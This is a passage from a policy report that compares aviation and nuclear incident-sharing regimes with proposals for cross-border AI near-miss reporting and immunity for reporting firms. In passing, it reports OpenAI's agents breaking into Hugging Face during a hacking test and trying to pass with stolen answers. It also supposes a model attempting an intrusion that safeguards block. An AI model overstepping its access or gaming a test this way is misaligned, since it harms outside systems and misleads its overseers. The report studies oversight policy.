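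Many cases fall between these two. A common test is whether another person with the same training could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, punishment will do little to prevent the next error and will teach colleagues to keep quiet. The test works for pilots because thousands of people do the same job under written procedures. For a frontier developer testing a new kind of model, there may be no comparable person.

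Just culture also protects pilots who report errors better than it protects those who admit they may be unfit to fly. Many pilots hesitate to seek psychiatric help because they could lose their medical certificate, according to WTOP News' *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026). Getting it back can take months, and a grounded pilot earns nothing in the meantime. Waiving penalties doesn't help, because grounding is a safety measure, not a penalty. A developer that reports a dangerous tendency in its model faces the same problem if the report is likely to delay the model's release.

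### What airlines, unions and the regulator share

Many American operators also have their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. At an airline, a committee with one member each from the company, the pilots' union and the FAA reads the reports and tries to agree on a response, which is usually training or a changed procedure. The FAA's member learns about any violation reported, but the agency has agreed in advance to respond leniently to honest errors. Operators can also pass these reports on to NASA.

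Airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights. A computer can pick out every landing that was too fast, whether or not the pilots reported it, which partly makes up for pilots' failure to report. The non-profit MITRE runs a national system that combines such recordings with reports from many airlines after removing identifying details.

Pooling matters most for small firms. The charter program received 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025, or about one per member every seven weeks. A firm with so few reports will rarely find a pattern on its own. AI developers are in a similar position if serious near-misses are rare at each company, but there are only a few companies that could pool their reports.

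### Which duties cross borders

The United States and China both belong to the 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs international civil aviation. Under its Annex 13, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, all of which may send a representative. The stated purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

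Annex 13 also covers some near-misses, which it calls "serious incidents" and defines as incidents with a high probability of an accident. Its examples include a near-collision that forces a pilot to take evasive action. Countries, including rivals, already have rules for notifying each other of these near-misses, and the examples reduce argument among officials about what counts. But the notice goes to countries with a connection to the aircraft, not to everyone who might learn from the event.

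Annex 19, which covers the larger flow of safety data, requires countries to set up mandatory and voluntary reporting systems. They must also protect voluntary reports from use in disciplinary, civil or criminal cases, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence. When a country finds a safety problem of interest to others, the annex provides for sharing the information with them once the countries have agreed how to protect it.

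Neither annex is binding in the way a domestic law is. Each contains standards, which countries are expected to follow, and recommended practices, which they are encouraged to follow. Under Article 38 of the convention, a country that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it by notifying the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that manages the convention. ICAO then tells the other members, but it cannot fine a country that ignores a standard.

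| Rule | Main duty | Who must follow it | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 26 | Investigate a serious accident to a foreign aircraft and admit observers from its home country | All members | None, though procedures apply only "so far as its laws permit" |
| Annex 13 standards | Notify the countries concerned, let them take part and publish a final report | Members that have not opted out | Notify ICAO of a difference |
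| Annex 19 standards | Run reporting systems and protect voluntary reports | Members that have not opted out | Notify ICAO of a difference |
| Recommended practices | Various additions to the standards | Nobody | None needed |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Report listed events and protect those who report them | EU countries, companies and aviation staff | None |

Regulation 376/2014 is much stricter because the European Union can enforce it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff must report listed events within 72 hours, and their organization then has 72 hours to inform the national authority. The duty covers near-misses because it includes events that could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrects the cause. Authorities generally may not take action over an unintended violation that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. The reports go into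 a shared European database.

Switzerland applies the regulation although it is not an EU member. Its aviation regulator, FOCA, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025, or about 41 a day. Many concern small aircraft and minor events, but the volume shows how much a mandatory system can collect when people trust the protections. European countries can accept a duty to report partly because they share courts and a regulator, which the United States and China do not.

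### The crash of China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737-800 dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. Boeing had built the aircraft in the United States, so Annex 13 entitled the United States to take part in the investigation, even though the convention's own article on investigations did not cover a Chinese aircraft crashing in China.

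China's aviation regulator notified the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the day of the crash. FlightGlobal (2022) reported that the board appointed a senior investigator, with Boeing, the engine maker CFM International and the FAA as technical advisers. After delays over visas and quarantine rules, seven American investigators reached China on 2 April. By then a laboratory in Washington was already extracting data from the cockpit voice recorder, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. investigators fly to China to aid in plane crash probe* (2022).

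Global Times' *China issues visas to NTSB investigators to support China Eastern B-737 crash* reports that the American NTSB promised to publish nothing about the crash because Annex 13 reserves that authority to the Chinese government. In May the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into its dive. A critic quoted by Aviacionline called such disclosures by American parties a violation of the convention. The Chinese regulator said the NTSB had confirmed that it had not given any information to the media.

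China published a preliminary report on 20 April 2022. It found no problem with the aircraft, crew or weather and gave no cause. China published short updates in 2023 and 2024 but none since. Under Annex 13, the investigating country should publish a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise make a public statement on each anniversary.

It is unclear why the regulator has stayed silent. Flightradar24's *China Eastern Airlines flight 5735 crashes en route to Guangzhou* reproduces in English a reply to a request for the progress report. The reply, which circulated on Chinese social media in May 2025, says that disclosure "may endanger national security and social stability", but nobody has publicly confirmed that it is genuine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) says that Xi Jinping's government sees major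 disasters as potential threats to social stability and has tightened control of information about them. The regulator did not answer the newspaper's questions.

On 1 May 2026 the NTSB published data from the flight recorder after a request under the US Freedom of Information Act. Someone had moved the fuel switches of both engines to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising. Back-and-forth movements of the control wheel suggest a struggle but don't prove one. An aviation consultant quoted in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026) cautions that the data do not establish who moved the switches or why.

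This release seems to contradict the NTSB's 2022 promise, but American law protects the agency's records of a foreign investigation only until the other country publishes a final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. That protection ended in March 2024. A rival that shares information with an American agency must therefore consider what the law may later force the agency to publish, whatever its investigators intended. Beijing would want to settle this point before sending anything sensitive about AI.

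The United States withheld material too. *China Eastern MU5735* (2026), on the aviation blog Fliegerfaust, reports that the NTSB released 1,959 of 2,818 relevant pages and withheld others to protect company secrets, privacy and internal deliberations. The NTSB also published no transcript of the voice recording. It had recovered four audio recordings, sent them to China and kept no copy.

That arrangement appeals to rivals because it let China get help from an American laboratory without leaving its most sensitive evidence in American hands. But it also means that nobody outside China can now check the recording against whatever Beijing eventually publishes. An AI developer that needed foreign experts to examine its logs could ask for the same terms, but digital copies are easy to make, and the developer would find it hard to confirm that nobody had kept one.

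The two countries exchanged much more than they told the public. The NTSB's report on the recorders dates from July 2022, within about four months of the crash. By then the Americans had evidence that a person, not a fault in the engines or fuel system, had shut off the fuel. That evidence mattered to every airline flying the same model, but the public had to wait almost four more years for it. The information still missing is about the crew, including who shut off the fuel and whether anyone could have noticed warning signs, and it is also the most embarrassing for China.

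China's delay is extreme, but late reports are common. Investigators have published final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024 and about 41% of fatal ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures reported by Airways. Some of the recent investigations will need more time. India had not published a final report a year after the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, but its investigators had issued the interim statement that Annex 13 requires. The rules seem to work better for getting experts into an investigation than for getting its results published.

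### What AI shares with aviation, and what it lacks

A pilot's report is one of more than 10,000 filed that month, so removing the name and flight number usually hides who wrote it. Anonymity would be much harder to provide for Developer A, because it would be one of only a handful of possible senders. Its engineers also have no licence for the government to suspend. Their main risk is retaliation by their employer, which waiving a government penalty would not prevent.

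Different airlines fly the same types of aircraft. Boeing has delivered more than 7,000 aircraft of the same 737 generation as the one that crashed in China, and a fault in one may exist in all of them. Frontier developers each build their own models, but they share some software and testing methods. This may be enough for many lessons to carry over, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own break-ins.

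NASA has technical skill, has no power to punish and runs no airline. No comparable neutral body exists between American and Chinese AI developers. Such a body is less necessary under Annex 13 because each side has something the other needs, as when China had the wreckage and the United States had the manufacturer. An AI developer can usually investigate its own near-miss without a rival's help, so the rival has less to offer in return for a report.

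One airline's crash can also hurt its competitors. Airlines cancelled nearly three-quarters of the flights scheduled in China on the day after the crash, although a wave of COVID-19 had already reduced travel. Boeing's shares initially fell by almost 8%, even though no one had found a fault in the aircraft. Frightened passengers may avoid flying with any airline, so each airline has a reason to help its competitors stay safe. AI developers have less reason to help each other, because a company that loses trust in one developer can buy from another the same day. An AI disaster serious enough to frighten customers away from the whole industry might change this, but near-miss reporting is supposed to start before such a disaster happens.

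Pilots have another reason to report, which AI developers mostly lack. They are aboard the aircraft and may be in the next crew to meet the same hazard.

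## What have nuclear operators shared since Chernobyl?

On the night of 29–30 November 1975, staff at the Leningrad nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union meant to shut down one of a reactor's two turbine generators for repair but disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor stopped automatically. A reactor that has just stopped builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and makes a restart very difficult for a day or two. A long shutdown would have hurt the plant's production figures, so the operators broke their own regulations and pulled out almost all the control rods, which hold back the chain reaction. Only one part of the core came back to power. The fuel there failed, a pressure tube burst, and staff later had to remove nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies.

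Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the accident mainly from memoirs. They report that radioactive material spread over the surrounding area and that nobody warned the population. Estimates of the amount released differ by a factor of about eleven.

The reactor was the first RBMK-1000, the type that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Its accident, more than ten years earlier, had exposed serious weaknesses in the design, but the people who would run the Chernobyl plant learned very little about it.

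### What Chernobyl's staff knew

The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the Energy Ministry. The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident itself. According to Yusov and colleagues, it did not let Energy Ministry staff take part or read the findings, although they were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. The day after the accident, a Chernobyl engineer who was training at Leningrad went to the control room and asked to see the shift log. The staff refused because the plant's director had forbidden them to share such information with the Energy Ministry. Officials blamed a factory defect in the burst tube, and the investigators' conclusions are still unpublished.

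Memoirs written decades later can be unreliable, but a stronger source supports the main point. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. The information did not pass between two ministries of the same government, let alone reach a foreign rival.

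One result of the investigation did reach Chernobyl. After 1975 the regulations required operators to shut down an RBMK if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought this rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. The operators did not know about the more serious danger, which was that with too few rods in the core, extra steam could speed up the reaction and so produce more steam. They also could not quickly check whether they were within the limit, because the computer that calculated this stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. They broke the rule for several hours on 25 April 1986 and again before the explosion.

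Chernobyl's operators had the remedy but no explanation, so they had no reason to treat it as essential. This qualifies the earlier argument that a developer can share a remedy while revealing little else. The general version of Developer A's report states both the cause and the remedy, and Developer A should leave the cause in even if it is the more embarrassing part.

A second warning reached Chernobyl but had no effect. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed a fault in the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore raise the power before lowering it. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but did not. His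 organization also announced a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but never imposed it. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur, but almost exactly those conditions occurred at Chernobyl. The IAEA's advisers think the fault was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, though they are not certain what started it.

The Soviet Union also had a public warning from its rival. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States had shown the need for better operator training, clearer control rooms and systematic study of past events. The IAEA's director general wrote in 1992 that the Soviet Union had not acted on these lessons. Secrecy explains why Chernobyl's staff knew so little about Leningrad, but not why the Soviet Union neglected the lessons of Ignalina and Three Mile Island. A reporting channel also needs a recipient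 with the duty and power to act.

### What the Soviet Union told the West

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their account of Chernobyl to foreign experts in Vienna. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Western specialists praised its candour and detail. Valery Legasov, who led the presentation, acknowledged weaknesses in the reactor's design but put most of the blame on the operators. The account left out the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible, and their first report largely repeated it.

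Foreign analysts found the gap using data the Soviet delegation had supplied. When some of them tried to simulate the rise in power, the known causes seemed too weak, so they looked for another and proposed the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. In 1992 the advisers shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design, and wrote that their first report would have been different had they known about the rods.

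A rival can therefore leave the worst fact out of a report that looks frank. This is harder when the report includes measurements, because outsiders can check whether the stated causes fully explain the observed result. That is a reason for Developer A to include some measurements from the event, even though they can also reveal what the model can do.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

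Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors. Every organization that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to it, according to the IAEA's *Operators*. Its members include operators in the United States, Russia and China. WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, according to Nawah, a member company in the United Arab Emirates.

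Because the members are operators, not governments, a report can reach a rival country's operators without passing through either government. Some members are state-owned, so for them this separation may be only formal.

WANO's first program was sharing reports of events. Prozesky of WANO told EPRI Journal (2017) that all members must report events that meet defined criteria, and that WANO was founded on the idea that prompt reports can prevent a repeat. WANO analyses the reports and sends the lessons to its members.

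WANO also inspects plants through peer reviews, in which a team from outside the company compares a plant's work with the industry's best practice. WANO originally aimed to review each reactor at least once every six years. It now visits plants every four years and reviews each company's headquarters every six. By 2018 every member had gone through at least one headquarters review, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). After each plant review, WANO gives the company's chief executive a confidential number that rates the plant's safety against that of other plants worldwide.

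A plant can decline a lot in four years, so WANO has added a more frequent check. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO now collects about 60 indicators from every reactor each quarter, including whether the maintenance backlog is growing. Such figures can reveal trouble without anyone having to admit a mistake. An AI equivalent might count how often monitors stop a model, or how many alerts staff have not yet examined.

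WANO has few ways to deal with a member that hides an event. It is not a regulator, so it can't withdraw an operating licence or order a shutdown. A visiting team might find the event in the plant's records, and the chief executive would then have to explain it to other operators. That pressure could be considerable in a small industry, but outsiders can't tell how much pressure WANO applies, because the findings are confidential.

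NASA protects pilots by removing names from their reports, but this would protect WANO's members less. There are only a few hundred reactors, so other operators could often guess where a serious event happened. WANO instead relies on restricting who can read a report. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so restricting access would probably suit them better than anonymity.

### The governments' reporting system

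Governments run a parallel system, the International Reporting System, through the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Each participating country has a national coordinator, and the coordinators meet every year in Vienna.

The system also produces published reports on lessons from the events. For one report, consultants sorted 246 events by their importance for safety and the value of their lessons, then reorganized the report and added a glossary to make it useful to readers outside the industry (NEA, 2021). WANO's members might speak more freely to each other, but a published report can reach plant designers, academics, worried local residents and governments that do not take part in the system.

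The number of events is small compared with NASA's figures and closer to what AI developers might produce if they reported only serious near-misses. Experts can read every report at that volume, so deciding which events to report matters more than processing the reports.

### The duty to notify other countries

The third arrangement covers emergencies. Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) on 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including four international organizations, according to the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

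The duty to notify applies when an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", along with fuel plants, waste facilities, transport and some other uses of radioactive material.

A country in this position has to do two things:

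- It must notify the countries that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith". The message states that an accident has happened, its nature, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. The IAEA then informs the other parties.
- It must promptly supply the information it has that could help others limit the harm. This includes the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the kind and amount of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures. It must add to this as the emergency develops.

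Because the two messages are separate, a country sends the warning before it understands the accident, and may give an assumed cause. The same arrangement for AI would avoid the choice between a late warning and an unreliable explanation that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in 2026. Each country must also keep a contact point open at all times and tell the others where it is. What happened to OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows why such a contact point matters.

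The convention covers some near-misses because a country must give notice of a release that is "likely to occur", even if engineers later prevent it. The main AI laws are mostly narrower. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's law, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

The convention would still not have required the Soviet Union to report the most useful warning before Chernobyl, the rod fault at Ignalina, because the fault released nothing. The Leningrad release is harder to classify. Yusov and colleagues write that contamination reached Scandinavia but had only slight effects on people and the environment. Soviet officials, who would have decided whether to notify, could have argued that the release had no significance for safety abroad. Developer A's blocked intrusion is more like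 the Ignalina fault, because others could learn from it but it caused no emergency.

Article 3 adds that countries "may" notify each other of accidents outside these rules, which can include accidents with nuclear weapons. The five states that openly had nuclear weapons in 1986 all declared they were ready to do so, according to a statement by Egypt in the IAEA's list of declarations. A diplomatic note from China (1986) limits its promise to accidents that might have radiological effects across a border.

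Enforcement of the convention is weak. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country can opt out of this when it joins, as the United States, the Soviet Union and China all did. A party can also leave with a year's notice. The risk of discovery gives countries a better reason to comply. Neighbours can measure radioactive material that crosses their borders, so a country that hides a large release is likely to be caught, unlike a developer that hides a blocked intrusion.

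| | WANO | International Reporting System | Early Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All operators of nuclear power plants | Governments, through national coordinators | 136 parties, mostly states |
| What they report | Events that meet agreed criteria | Events with lessons for other plants | Actual or likely releases that could matter abroad |
| Who learns of it | Members | Governments, and the public through selected lessons | Affected countries and the IAEA, then the other parties |
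| Purpose | Prevent a repeat | Prevent a repeat | Limit the harm from this accident |

Only the convention is a notification system under this report's definitions. The other two are for information sharing, the category that most near-misses would fall under.

### Has WANO made reactors safer?

WANO has plausibly improved safety, but this is hard to prove. Every operator belongs, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Much else also changed after Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's advisers, the Soviet Union added fixed neutron absorbers to its RBMK reactors, sped up the emergency shutdown and put a display of the rod margin in the control room. These changes could have prevented a second Chernobyl even if operators had shared no information.

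The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which followed an earthquake and tsunami, showed the limits of the system almost 22 years after WANO was founded. WANO then set up 12 projects on subjects including early notification of events, emergency plans, on-site storage of used fuel and the basic safety of plant designs. It also widened its peer reviews. WANO had probably been too weak in some of these areas, since it needed to strengthen so many, but better reviews might not have prevented damage from a tsunami of that size.

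WANO could produce better evidence. It has decades of review reports, its own safety ratings and now quarterly figures from every reactor. Researchers could use these to test whether plants improve faster after a review than before it, or whether a type of event becomes rarer after members read about it. Confidentiality makes such studies difficult for outsiders, but WANO could reduce this problem by publishing results for groups of plants without naming any of them.

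Critics also object that confidentiality shields poor operators. People who live near a badly rated plant can't see its rating, nor can a foreign government downwind, and even other companies may not know it. Prozesky said in 2017 that he would like chief executives to discuss their ratings with each other, which suggests that many did not. A chief executive who receives a bad rating in private can fix the plant or postpone the expense.

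Defenders of confidentiality argue that operators would hide more from reviewers who published their findings. This argument is convincing where a separate regulator can inspect and close the plant, because the public then doesn't depend on WANO for protection. It is less convincing where the regulator is weak. The IAEA's advisers found, for example, that the Soviet regulator lacked independence and could not resist pressure to produce electricity. A group of AI developers that kept its findings confidential would have the same weakness in any country where no authority can order a developer to stop.

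### Do AI developers believe that one accident harms them all?

In its account of its own history, WANO says operators saw that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". This can mean that other plants may have the same fault. It can also mean that an accident damages the whole industry, including companies without the fault, because the public and governments turn against nuclear power.

AI developers have acted as if they share faults. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to search its own records. They have shown less sign of expecting to share the damage from one another's incidents. Anthropic took care to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's, which suggests it hoped customers and regulators would judge it separately.

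Western nuclear professionals also tried to distance themselves at first. After Chernobyl, they stressed how its RBMK reactor differed from their own and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But their companies joined Soviet operators in WANO three years later. AI developers could likewise cooperate in private even if they distance themselves from each other in public.

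AI developers would find it harder to share near-miss reports than nuclear operators did, because they compete for the same customers around the world. A French electricity company loses very little if a Japanese one learns to run its pumps more safely. Rival states can also learn almost nothing about a country's weapons from a report about a pump. The Leningrad plant was an exception because a weapons ministry ran it and treated a civilian accident as a secret.

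In the earlier calculation for a single near-miss, the sender gained 1 unit by making the rival safer and lost 3 by reporting, including 1.5 from leaked capability and 1 from political embarrassment. Suppose that a closed membership like WANO's cuts the embarrassment to 0.2. A nuclear operator that leaks no capability then loses only 0.7, so it gains more than it loses by reporting, even if nobody would otherwise have discovered the event. For an AI near-miss the loss is 2.2, because the rival is a member and reads the report, so keeping it from the public doesn't prevent the capability leak. If the sender also uses the general version of the report, which cuts the leaked capability to 0.3, the loss falls to 1, equal to the gain.

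## Can immunity get developers to report to their own government?

If Developer A does not report its blocked intrusion, Washington has nothing to tell Beijing through the incident channel. A law can require companies to report, but it works poorly when nobody else can see the event. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many people don't report adverse reactions to vaccines even when reporting is mandatory. It suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors or other incentives.

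### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a regulator could fine Developer A for running its test in a badly sealed environment. Developer A reports the near-miss. A month later, the owner of the outside computer finds traces of the attempt and sends its own logs to the regulator. Whether the regulator can still fine Developer A depends on which protection the law offers.

| Protection | What Developer A gets | What the regulator may still do with the owner's logs |
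|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | No fine if it met set conditions, such as reporting within ten days | Check whether Developer A met the conditions, and fine it if it did not |
| Amnesty | Forgiveness for past violations if it comes forward before a closing date | Look for violations that the amnesty does not cover |
| Use immunity | A promise that nobody will use the report as evidence against it | Impose the full fine if the logs prove the violation on their own |
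| Full immunity from prosecution | No prosecution for this event, whatever evidence turns up | Order safety measures, but not prosecute |

Use immunity has a weaker and a stronger form. Suppose the report leads the regulator to ask for Developer A's monitoring records, which show that staff dismissed two earlier alerts. The weaker form lets the regulator use those records, while the stronger form, called derivative-use immunity, allows this only if the regulator shows that it obtained them independently of the report.

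Even full immunity leaves developers with some risks. Customers may leave, and the owner of the computer may still sue unless the law also blocks civil claims. If the computer were in China, a US promise of immunity would not bind a Chinese court.

Governments don't have to offer companies any of these protections. In American law, the constitutional right against self-incrimination doesn't cover corporations, so a legislature can require a company to report on itself. Immunity is a way to get better compliance, and a legislature has to decide whether that is worth the fines it gives up.

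### What the American state laws cover

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the main reporting duties come from states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it identically, according to Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. Most of the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires harm. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage from a theft of weights appears only in a separate chapter on whistleblowers. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure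 more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The exception for a model that deceives its developer applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models may have deceived the company, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may have used every available means without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion for tests of deception probably did not apply. Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

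They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, and later facts could change their answer about deception. Developer A's case is easier because its near-miss involved neither harm nor deception.

Arnold and Llerena object that the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived the company, which the company often can't tell without investigating. They would require a report whenever an event is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security, which would cover Developer A's near-miss.

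California might already learn of the blocked intrusion by another route. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If Developer A is that large and discussed the intrusion in such an assessment, the summary could mention it. New York and Illinois have similar rules. But Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a duty to assessments can encourage companies to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

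### Who reads the report

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Such a brief report would reveal little sensitive information to a rival, but it would also do little to help the rival prevent a similar incident, because the form doesn't cover the cause or the remedy.

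The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The office may forward them to the federal government but doesn't have to, which adds a step before an American developer's report could reach Beijing. Before forwarding a report, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

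The law protects a developer that gets the facts wrong. It can amend its report later, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That would help a company that delays reporting to learn more, as OpenAI did with its Medicare notice. But no clause stops the state's attorney general from using an accurate report against the company that filed it.

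New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires the state office that receives the reports to consider forwarding them to the attorney general. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could arguably extend the duty to near-misses without a new law.

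Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report, but they must send the report directly to the attorney general as well as to the emergency management agency, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots send their reports to NASA instead of the regulator.

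California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. California's legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An outside contractor who watched Developer A's test would therefore have little protection under any of these laws.

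### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but not near-misses like Developer A's. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm. These include two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects developers less than use immunity does, because a regulator can still use the facts in the report.

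China's shortest reporting deadlines are in its general cybersecurity rules. The Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report an incident above a set level of severity. Most other companies have four hours. These rules, too, cover only incidents that did damage, so they would not apply to a blocked intrusion.

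Unlike California's law, they let officials reduce or waive a company's liability if it had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported as required. This is close to a safe harbor, but officials decide case by case, so a company can't be sure when it files that it will be protected.

China's rules on AI emergencies are less specific. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines are not binding, and neither document gives Developer A a clear duty to report an event in which a safeguard worked.

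Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose several additions. Developers and the authorities would set up dedicated channels for disclosing incidents. Companies and agencies would also rehearse past incidents and near-misses. After an emergency, the company would hold a "blameless postmortem", an investigation that looks for failures without punishing the people involved. This would make engineers more willing to talk to their employer, but it would not protect the employer from its regulator. Zhang and colleagues do not include legal immunity among the measures they list for each phase of an emergency.

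| Rules | Must Developer A report? | Usual deadline for incidents | Protection for a company that reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | 15 days | Confidentiality, and tolerance of honest mistakes |
| New York | No, though regulators could arguably add a duty | 72 hours | Confidentiality, and tolerance of honest mistakes |
| Illinois | No | 72 hours | Only anonymized totals in the state's annual report |
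| EU AI Act and code | No | Two days or more, depending on the harm | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| China's cybersecurity rules | No | One to four hours | Officials may reduce or waive liability |

### Why cartels confess

Competition law offers the best-known evidence that immunity can make companies confess. The US Justice Department runs a leniency program for members of cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. The first member to confess escapes criminal prosecution if it stops taking part and helps convict the others.

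The program began in 1978 but attracted about one application a year while prosecutors could refuse a company that qualified. In 1993 the department made protection automatic for companies that confess before an investigation starts and extended it to their employees who cooperate. Applications then rose to more than one a month, by the department's count. If AI developers behave similarly, fewer will report under a clause saying officials "may" waive liability than under a narrower promise they can rely on.

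The economist Nathan Miller tested the effect of the 1993 reform in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using 20 years of American cases. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate for cartels by 62% and cut their formation rate by 59%. These figures depend on a model of how cartels behave, because nobody can count undetected cartels.

Leniency works because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. Suppose two companies fix prices, the fine is 100, and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching them unaided. A company that confesses pays no fine but loses 12 in profits and damages claims. If each is certain that the other will stay silent, neither confesses, because the expected fine is only 10. But if one of them thinks there is a 3% chance that its partner will confess, silence costs

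0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 10 = 12.7

and it does better to confess first.

Developer A has no such partner. Suppose it faces the same possible fine and the same 10% chance of discovery, and would lose 12 from leaked information, delay and scrutiny if it reported. Its expected fine for staying silent is 10, so it stays silent even when offered full immunity, which removes the fine but not the other losses. An extra fine of 30 for concealment would raise the expected fine to 13 and make reporting with immunity the better choice.

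Fines for concealment would have to be much larger than they are now. A developer that hides a reportable incident in California risks a fine of at most $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was spending every two days in October to review its agents' records. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $100,000. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. But neither law penalizes developers for staying silent about near-misses that fall outside its reporting requirements.

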